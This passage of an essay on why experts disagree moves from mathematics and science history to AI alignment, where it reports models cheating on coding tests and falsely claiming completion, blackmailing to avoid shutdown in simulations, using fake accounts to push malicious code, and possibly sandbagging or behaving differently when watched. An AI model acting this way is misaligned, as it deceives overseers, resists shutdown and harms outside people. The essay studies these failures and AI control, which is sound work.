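Programming errors are a smaller worry. In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. An older version of a separate checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after someone reported the problem, according to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Ordinary written proofs have errors too. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but none of the three it has since retracted did.

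### What ability adds when answers can be checked

In 2026 AI systems provided several examples of what greater ability does without new evidence.

One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. A polynomial map moves each point to a new one using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near a point. The conjecture is that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the first.

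By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that nobody was likely to find it by brute force. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. For 87 years mathematicians had the data they needed but nobody able to find the example, and once it was found there was nothing to argue about.

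Similar technology was soon used in physics, where answers are harder to check. According to Woit, less than 15 hours after the counterexample appeared online, someone submitted a largely AI-generated paper that claimed to derive results about quantum field theory from it. Woit thinks the paper is worthless but not obviously different from many others in high-energy theory. He has long criticized that field, so others may be less harsh.

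Mathematicians can also agree and be wrong when they have no proof. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ steps. Over several decades researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the final answer to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows each therefore takes about a billion steps, ten times as many as if the exponent were 2. The researchers knew the subject as well as anyone, yet a survey of them before November would have found substantial agreement on the wrong number.

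Experts still disagree about how close they are to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe the answer is no. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, written after a week of AI results in the field, Aaronson said he now felt in his bones that a proof was not far away. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Both would know how to check a proof if they had one, but they have no comparable way to check a forecast of when it will arrive.

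The AI results clearly support the idea that some questions stay open because people lack the ability to answer them, but they provide less evidence about disputes. Mathematicians had not divided into rival schools over the Jacobian conjecture, and they accepted the answer quickly because they could check it themselves.

### Who makes the tests?

Someone who attributes expert disagreement to limited intelligence can accept this history and still object that inventing a decisive test takes intelligence, so a field may lack feedback because nobody in it has been intelligent enough to devise one.

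The discovery of the background radiation supports this objection. In 1941 Andrew McKellar used starlight absorbed by molecules in space to calculate that the molecules were at about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. The background radiation was keeping them at that temperature, but nobody recognised it. Alpher and Herman published their prediction seven years later, and astronomers made no serious attempt to test it until the 1960s, although some of the necessary radio technology already existed. An abler community might have ended the dispute a decade or more earlier. In geology, two journals rejected Morley's paper about the magnetic stripes in 1963, so some experts failed to recognise the right idea when they read it.

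Wegener could not have detected 2 cm of movement with the instruments of his day, however able he was. Mason had access to the type of magnetometer he used because engineers had developed it for finding submarines, not because geologists had become more able. Other tests depend on when a natural event happens. Edmond Halley predicted in 1705 that a comet would return around 1758, and astronomers had to wait for it to test his prediction.

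| Question | When someone had the key idea | When the test came | What caused most of the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Halley's comet return? | 1705 | 1758 | Time |
| Do continents move? | 1912 | 1966 | Instruments, and later the interpretation of the stripes |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 1916 | 2015 | Instruments |
| Did the universe begin hot? | 1948 | 1964–65 | Partly a failure to look |
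| Is the Jacobian conjecture true? | 1939 | 2026 | Ability |

The last column is a judgement, and someone could argue that more capable engineers would have detected gravitational waves sooner. But if every missing instrument counts as a lack of ability, the limited-ability explanation becomes circular again, because no possible history could be evidence against it. Its defenders therefore have to identify tests that people could have carried out with what they already had. Such a test was available for the background radiation, but not for Halley's comet.

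Even when able people create the test, its result can persuade experts whom reasoning alone did not. Alpher and Herman's calculation did not persuade supporters of the steady state in 1948, but the measurement persuaded most of them after 1965, although their reasoning ability had not improved. The objection therefore shows that a field of abler people would often get its feedback sooner, but it gives little reason to think they could have agreed without it.

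Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of how far ability can go on old evidence. The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026) that he wants to know whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory implies, a tiny discrepancy that general relativity explains.

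*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a more modest test of the same kind. Two models tried to match a recent training method they had not seen, and the better one achieved only 15% of the method's gain. Stronger models might do better, but a fair version of Hassabis's test would also require removing later knowledge from both the training data and the questions.

A system that passed would show that physicists had enough evidence in 1911 for a sufficiently able reasoner to find the theory, but not that they had enough to accept it. Modern examiners could pick out the right theory because they already know it, but physicists in 1911 would have had to compare it with its rivals. Einstein himself published a figure that year for how much the sun bends starlight, and it was half the correct one. Astronomers went to Brazil in 1912 to photograph stars near the sun during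 an eclipse, but it rained. Another group went to Crimea in 1914 and had to stop when war broke out. Astronomers did not get usable photographs until 1919.

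## Which alignment questions cannot be tested before deployment, and do experts agree on them?

The most informative test of a powerful AI system would be to give it real power and watch what it does. If it proved dangerous, alignment researchers might find out too late to stop it, so they may not get a second attempt. Astronomers, by contrast, could wait for another eclipse when rain spoiled one, because the failed test did no harm.

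The feedback researchers can get before a company releases a system varies by alignment question, from excellent to almost none.

| Question | Best feedback before release | What experts can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model cheat on this task? | Running the model and checking its work | What counts as cheating |
| Will a model that behaves well in evaluations also behave well when it has real power? | Alignment proxies, such as simulated emergencies | Whether the simulation is enough like the real thing |
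| What would a far more capable system want? | Arguments, and analogies with weaker systems | Nearly everything, including which arguments deserve weight |

The question of what a far more capable system would want belongs to conceptual alignment research, the part of the field that nobody can check by experiment or formal proof.

### From direct tests to proxies

Developers can find out whether a model cheats by giving it a task and observing what it does. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, cite results from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29% of samples. Anyone with access to the models can check these figures by repeating the evaluations.

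Direct testing is much less useful when a failure is rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all miss the behaviour is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in a million uses, a thousand tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Researchers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular model can reach three million uses quickly, but only after release.

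Researchers mostly use simulations to test how models behave in high-stakes situations. In 2025 they reported scenarios in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more kinds of failure in simulations, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. According to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*, developers had trained the same models not to blackmail, but this did not prevent the new failures. Passing one simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another, and even weaker evidence of how it will behave in real life. Failing a simulation may also be weaker evidence than it seems if the model treated the scenario as fiction.

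AISI accidentally ran a more realistic test in 2026. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

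Based on 43 runs, the true rate of such behaviour in this setting probably lies between about 11% and 35%. More runs would narrow that range but would not settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations differ over whether this is because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, so researchers need a different kind of evidence to choose between them, such as a reliable way to detect when a model recognises a test.

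The same worry was the main point of disagreement when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR thought the model's awareness of evaluations might weaken Anthropic's case that the model was well aligned.

Experts disagree even about how to describe models they use every day. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026) argues against people at AI companies who call today's models fairly well aligned. One reader, probably one of those people, objected to the post's overall tone but not to any of its particular claims. Two people who accept the same facts about a model but disagree over whether to call it "pretty aligned" or "pretty misaligned" need shared criteria more than they need another experiment.

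### When nobody notices the error

AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the remaining alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues analyse a version of this plan, similar to ones that Joe Carlsmith and others have proposed. Researchers first confirm that an AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They then use copies of this agent to study the next, slightly more capable one. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

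P(the next agent is not scheming | the evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, they deploy the next agent and use it to assess its successor, and so on up to systems far more capable than any human.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that honest agents and careful humans could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without anyone noticing the error. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because an early agent is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

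They expect such errors because alignment involves so many of the fuzzy tasks described earlier. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, measure its performance on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can measure only proxies, and someone must then judge how well a score on an honesty evaluation, for example, predicts what a much more powerful model will do. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but when a task is hard to supervise, human approval is not a reliable sign that the work is right.

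Researchers must also combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each report that the next agent is not scheming. Each paper has a 90% chance of reporting this if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Someone who starts with a 20% probability of scheming, and treats the papers as independent, will conclude that the probability is about 1 in 236,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent would get the same reassuring results as a safe one. Given that chance, the probability of scheming is about 1 in 41, and a hundred more papers based on the theory would hardly change it, as with the uncertain safety test described earlier. Even if every paper is correct given its assumptions, the safety assessment could be too optimistic by a factor of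 thousands.

Scientists in other fields make similar mistakes and usually recover. The mistake about the aether, for example, harmed nobody. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error, and they want agents to do these judgement tasks reliably the first time.

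They give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in research by AI agents than in research by humans. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents share training data and often the same weights, so they are more likely to make the same errors. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between results. Finally, a solution for a superhuman system may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

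Training for approval is the most convincing of the five reasons. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but developers apply this pressure to agents far more directly. The argument about alien mistakes is less certain, because an error that looks strange to humans may be easier to notice, and other AI systems could help look for it. Only the last reason depends mainly on limited human ability, while the others concern misleading feedback or too little time to check.

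Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such tasks, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on a related task that is easy to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better ones. But they can't measure whether the skill carried over if nobody can tell a good design from a bad one. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate it until a human has only one step to check. But some of those parts will still require judgement, and existing methods lack a way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

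Their argument is itself conceptual, but researchers could test parts of it. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. Researchers could also give agents finished projects whose results the agents have not seen, so that the researchers already know the right answer. Such experiments would show how well people catch errors made by today's agents, but not how well they would catch those of a much more capable agent.

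### Is there only one try?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superhuman AI. While a system is too weak to overpower people, developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Once a system is strong enough, a serious mistake may leave nobody able to correct it, and the developers will have to rely on methods that have worked only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

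The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, thinks a sudden, huge leap in intelligence is unlikely. He also points out that developers can observe and correct a model in a wide range of situations, including ones they design to make it fail. On this view, the first dangerous system will resemble systems people have already studied closely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. But the report lists as one limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as a model grows.

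Both sides can accept that nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone. They disagree about how much people can learn beforehand, which depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. The Mythos 5 incident gives each side some support. The harm was limited, Anthropic and AISI investigated it, and AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, so people did learn from it. The blackmail simulations are less encouraging, because correcting one behaviour did not prevent related ones.

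Gradual progress does not remove the risk either. Smaller steps between systems make each judgement about the next one easier, but they also require more judgements. If 20 successive assessments each had an independent 1% chance of missing a fatal error, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%.

Nobody can fully test in advance how large the next step in AI progress will be, so researchers also cannot be sure that progress will stay gradual. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is vastly uncertain whether AI systems that improve AI research will suddenly lead to ones capable of overpowering humanity. That makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

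People's answers to these questions can lead them to judge a company's work differently even if they agree on everything it has done. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its approach can solve the problem, while the situation looks grim to someone who thinks the problem is much harder than that approach can handle.

### How evaluators judge risk without a decisive test

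Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, but thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". No experiment shows which rating is right. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that for an earlier assessment, his team defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its monitoring, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine ways things could go wrong.

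The August report also builds its case from many smaller claims. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four narrower arguments, two of which make it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four, which is reasonable only if they supply partly separate evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and if they do, several of the arguments may weaken together.

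Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

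The two organisations agreed on the rating but not on the reasons for it, so their agreement may not last. If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as models improve, unless safeguards or alignment also improve. If it is low mainly because of alignment training, a more capable model could be just as safe.

Waiting to see what happens would reveal little about who is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% on the first estimate and 90% on the second. After such a year, someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible should put only 52% on the lower one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the higher one.

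METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from AI systems that automate research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR could catch that error by checking the responses, but judging how much the survey revealed about catastrophic risk was much harder.

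In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported a low rating, this time for the July models, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers now had much more access to the company's data. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

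This suggests that more data is not enough. A more able evaluator might find the right interpretation, but would still have to show colleagues why it was right. Cotra thinks the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Those are problems of feedback and shared criteria. Outside experts also lack most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

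### When sceptics and worried experts worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long, careful discussion brings experts on AI risk closer to agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

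Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants who changed their estimates did not credit the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried said that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI. The institute's work on these collaborations appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its central result is that neither side changed its long-term view in any important way.

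The remaining gap is large. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a Bayesian would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world where a catastrophe is coming as in one where it is not.

Participants agreed on some cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5.

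An invented example shows why resolving a crux can reduce disagreement so little. A worried expert thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find this ability. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they did and 15% if they did not, so her current estimate is 24%. A sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that they will find it. He would put the risk at 3% if they did and 0.5% if they did not, so his current estimate is 1%. If evaluators find the ability, both experts become more worried, but the gap between their estimates grows from 23 to 27 percentage points. If evaluators don't find it, the gap shrinks to 14.5 points.

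These results mostly fit the missing-feedback explanation. The participants were able people who spent many hours on the question and could summarise each other's arguments well, and almost nothing they could observe by 2030 would settle the dispute. The two groups also lacked shared criteria. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

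The study cannot rule out the limited-ability explanation, because all 22 people may have lacked the ability to see which starting point was better. It also cannot show how much experts disagree in general, because the institute chose participants who disagreed, and people in one intellectual community recommended the worried experts.

The two groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Part of the original dispute was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and what kind of disaster to expect. The groups came closer although feedback on a thousand-year forecast is even worse than feedback on a forecast for 2100, so agreement among experts does not show that a question can be tested.

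### Track records and surveys

Forecasters' records on short-term questions might show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The institute examined this in 2025 using forecasts that 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts had made in a 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

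The domain experts had been less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions. More importantly, people's short-term accuracy had no clear relationship to how worried they were about long-term risks. If the better forecasters had tended towards one answer, that would have supported the limited-ability explanation. The result fits the missing-feedback explanation better, since feedback on the short-term questions did not point to an answer on the long-term ones. This is only a modest test, because long-term questions may not require the same skill as short-term forecasting.

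Larger surveys also find wide disagreement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents estimated the chance of such an outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second risk is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Some respondents were therefore probably giving rough impressions instead of careful estimates, and better tests of AI systems would not remove this limitation of human judgement.

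Some experts may also disagree because they have not heard the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

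Neither missing feedback nor limited intelligence explains this well, because people can learn what instrumental convergence means without a new experiment or a higher IQ. Familiarity may not cause worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Knowing the arguments also did not produce agreement among the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants, whose median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

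## What does each explanation predict for those alignment questions?

Suppose that in ten years alignment researchers are far more capable than today, because AI systems do most of the work or because someone has found a way to make people more intelligent. Whether they would agree about what a superhuman AI system would want before anyone built one depends on why they disagree now.

The difference is easy to calculate with the earlier battery example, where the experts' estimates were 20 / (1 + nt) years apart. There, n was the number of shared observations and t was how much the experts learned from each one. Loosely, for an alignment question, n can represent all the evidence that bears on it and t can represent the researchers' ability.

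| Relevant evidence | Gap with today's researchers (t = 0.25) | Gap with abler researchers (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, now or later (n = 0) | 20 | 20 |
| Already available, but hard to interpret (n = 12) | 5 | 1.5 |
| None now, but abler researchers find a way to get some (n rises from 0 to 12) | 20 | 1.5 |

If feedback is missing and nobody can get it, greater ability won't resolve the disagreement. But if the evidence already exists and researchers lack the ability to understand it, abler researchers will agree once they do. Able researchers may also create their own feedback, as scientists sometimes have. Agreement alone would not show whether researchers had understood old evidence or collected new evidence, since the gap ends at 1.5 either way. An observer would have to check whether a new test came before the agreement.

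| | If feedback is missing | If ability is missing | If ability creates feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do abler researchers produce first? | Better arguments on every side | Arguments that persuade their opponents | Tests that both sides accept |
| Does agreement grow without new tests? | No | Yes | No |
| Where should effort go? | New tests and better proxies | More able researchers, human or AI | Able researchers who work on tests |

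The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, for example, disagree about why newer models behaved better in the institute's tests. If feedback is missing, cleverer analysts would write better defences of both views. If ability is missing, a cleverer analyst would find something in the existing records that convinces everyone. If ability creates feedback, someone would build a reliable way to detect when a model recognises a test, and both organisations would agree to trust it before seeing the result.

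If more capable researchers came to agree through argument alone, and later events proved them right, that would count heavily against the missing-feedback explanation. If they produced neither agreement nor tests, the limited-ability explanation's prediction would have failed, but its defenders could still say that the researchers were not capable enough. To rule out that reply, defenders should say in advance how much ability they think the question requires.

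### Making people more intelligent

If researchers lack ability, one solution is to increase it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for halting the development of superhuman AI and using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can work on alignment. In 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, surveyed possible methods, including editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to computers, and selecting embryos or editing their genes. Benson-Tilsen thinks work on embryos is the most promising.

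Under the assumptions about IQ used earlier, raising a group's average from 100 to 115 makes scores above 160 about 43 times as common in that group. Enhancing human intelligence may also be safer than relying on AI systems to do the research. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that enhanced humans might have human-like values by default, whereas developers still have to work out how to give such values to an AI system.

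But children born with edited genes would need about 20 years to grow up, and more time to learn the field. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, but worries that waiting for it would require the world to hold back AI development for too long. The only fast form of enhancement he knows of is whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), which nobody can do yet.

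Another option to try before enhancement is recruiting people who are already exceptionally intelligent. Roughly 250,000 people alive today have IQs above 160, and very few of them can be working on alignment. If that level is enough, recruiting them would be much faster than raising a new generation. Enhancement is necessary only if alignment requires more ability than almost anyone has.

A different objection is that less able people could not tell which gifted researcher was right. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about AI in a remark that Carlsmith quotes. He says that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can) spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. Both men were honest, and yet "people can't figure out who's right". Yudkowsky concludes that people would do even worse at judging alignment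 research by an AI that might be lying.

The same remark counts against relying on enhanced humans. Two of them might disagree, and a government or company would then have to choose between arguments that its own experts could not fully follow. Advocates can reply that enhanced researchers would agree much more than Yudkowsky and Christiano do. The limited-ability explanation implies this, but if missing feedback is the problem, enhanced researchers would probably disagree too.

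### Can people check what they could not produce?

The objection is weaker if people can check an alignment proposal that they could never have written. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people could not check any AI's plan for making the world safe before using it. Christiano replied that this was probably wrong, because in practice checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. Later that year the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that checking is not easier in general.

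Both sides can find clear examples, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it and sometimes harder. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took 87 years to find, but almost anyone who knows some algebra can check it. On the other hand, a beginner can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

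How easy a claim is to check depends partly on the kind of claim. If an AI system reports that a safety plan overlooks a particular danger, a researcher can usually check whether that danger is real, but if it reports that the plan overlooks nothing, the researcher has nothing in particular to check. Alignment researchers need the second kind of claim, because a plan that handles nine dangers out of ten may still fail.

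Checking a proposal can also be easier than producing one and still be too unreliable to act on. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 alignment proposals, and 10 of them would work. A reviewer approves 90% of the ones that would work and 20% of the ones that would not. She approves 9 good proposals and 198 bad ones, so only about 4% of those she approves would work. Christiano could say that she has roughly quadrupled the chance of picking a working proposal, with far less effort than it takes to write one, while Yudkowsky could say that anyone who acts on her approval will probably fail.

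More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. If three of them had to approve each proposal, about 7 good proposals and 8 bad ones would pass, so nearly half of the approved proposals would work. If all three made the same mistakes, the share that worked would still be about 4%.

Human reviewers in AI research seem unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had rerun the process. However, conference reviewers mostly judge how interesting a paper is and have little time to look for errors, so careful checking of a single safety plan could be much more reliable.

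Many people have examined Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments without settling their dispute. This could be because checking the arguments is hard, or because there is too little evidence to show who is right. In the second case, a reviewer could find every mistake in both arguments and still not know which conclusion is true.

### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check, with the goal of building an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself be such a system. Carlsmith expects it to be much easier, and thinks humans could keep supervising the work.

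The plan depends on how people evaluate different kinds of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics, people judge ideas with experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can judge ideas only by thinking and arguing about them. These categories depend on how people can test an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because astronomers could test its predictions.

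The argument can be put in four steps:

1. People have a good record of judging research that they can check with experiments or formal methods, and a much weaker record with conceptual research.
2. Much alignment research can be checked by experiment, so developers have a good chance of automating it at the level of top human experts.
3. With huge amounts of automated experimental research, they could test and improve methods for evaluating the work of AI systems.
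4. Those methods would help them safely automate conceptual alignment research as well.

The plan requires people to automate conceptual research before they have done much of it. Carlsmith argues that this isn't circular, because developers likewise don't need to do a lot of physics to build an AI system that can automate physics.

The third step contains most of the plan's originality. In one experiment Carlsmith suggests, physicists who don't know string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, would try to reproduce recent results in it with help from an AI system that has not seen them. If they succeed, the method lets people get correct answers in a field where they cannot judge the work unaided. Researchers could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

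Other experiments would help people decide when to trust an AI system whose work they cannot follow. For example, researchers could train a system on easy physics problems and see whether it remains reliable on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on even harder problems. Researchers could also study the system's internal workings for signs that it is trying to deceive them. People already rely on indirect evidence when they trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation.

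These experiments would be new tests, so Carlsmith is in effect betting that ability creates feedback. The plan requires AI systems to produce methods that people can see working on questions with known answers, not to become so persuasive that everyone accepts their arguments.

The weak point is the move from those questions to alignment. A method that helps physicists with string theory may not help anyone judge a claim about superintelligence, and no experiment can fully settle whether it will. Critics of automated alignment research therefore reply that people ultimately have only their own fallible judgement to evaluate alignment. Developers who want more capable systems have firmer measures, such as how much money the systems earn. They can also recover from a failed attempt, which may not be possible after an alignment failure.

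Carlsmith accepts much of this. Any argument that an AI system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. Experts might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman research. But the plan is only to get work as good as the best human experts', which experts should find easier to judge.

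It is also unclear who would decide what counts as expert-level work, since alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree about whether an argument is original or forceful even when they disagree about its conclusion. That agreement could be enough to train a system to write good philosophy, but it would not show which philosophical views are true.

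Another objection is that nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves when it has a real chance to take over. Carlsmith replies that people often predict behaviour in situations they have never observed. For example, someone who has never handed a friend a butcher's knife can still be confident that the friend wouldn't stab them with it. This is a good reply if the system's behaviour in tests is sincere, but a scheming system might behave well because it knows it is being watched.

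Scheming makes the whole plan harder, because a scheming AI system could insert errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice, or hold back its best work. Carlsmith hopes that early systems will not scheme, or that researchers will be able to detect and prevent it. If both hopes fail, people might still get useful experimental research from a scheming system by checking everything very carefully, but Carlsmith considers this dangerous and would rather slow AI development. Even if no system schemes, researchers may not have enough time, and Carlsmith thinks slowing development would be extremely valuable in that case too.

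The plan requires much less unaided human judgement than trusting AI systems outright. But people must still make the final judgement about whether a method that worked elsewhere will also work for alignment, and two able people could disagree about that for a long time.

### How AI agents do without an answer key

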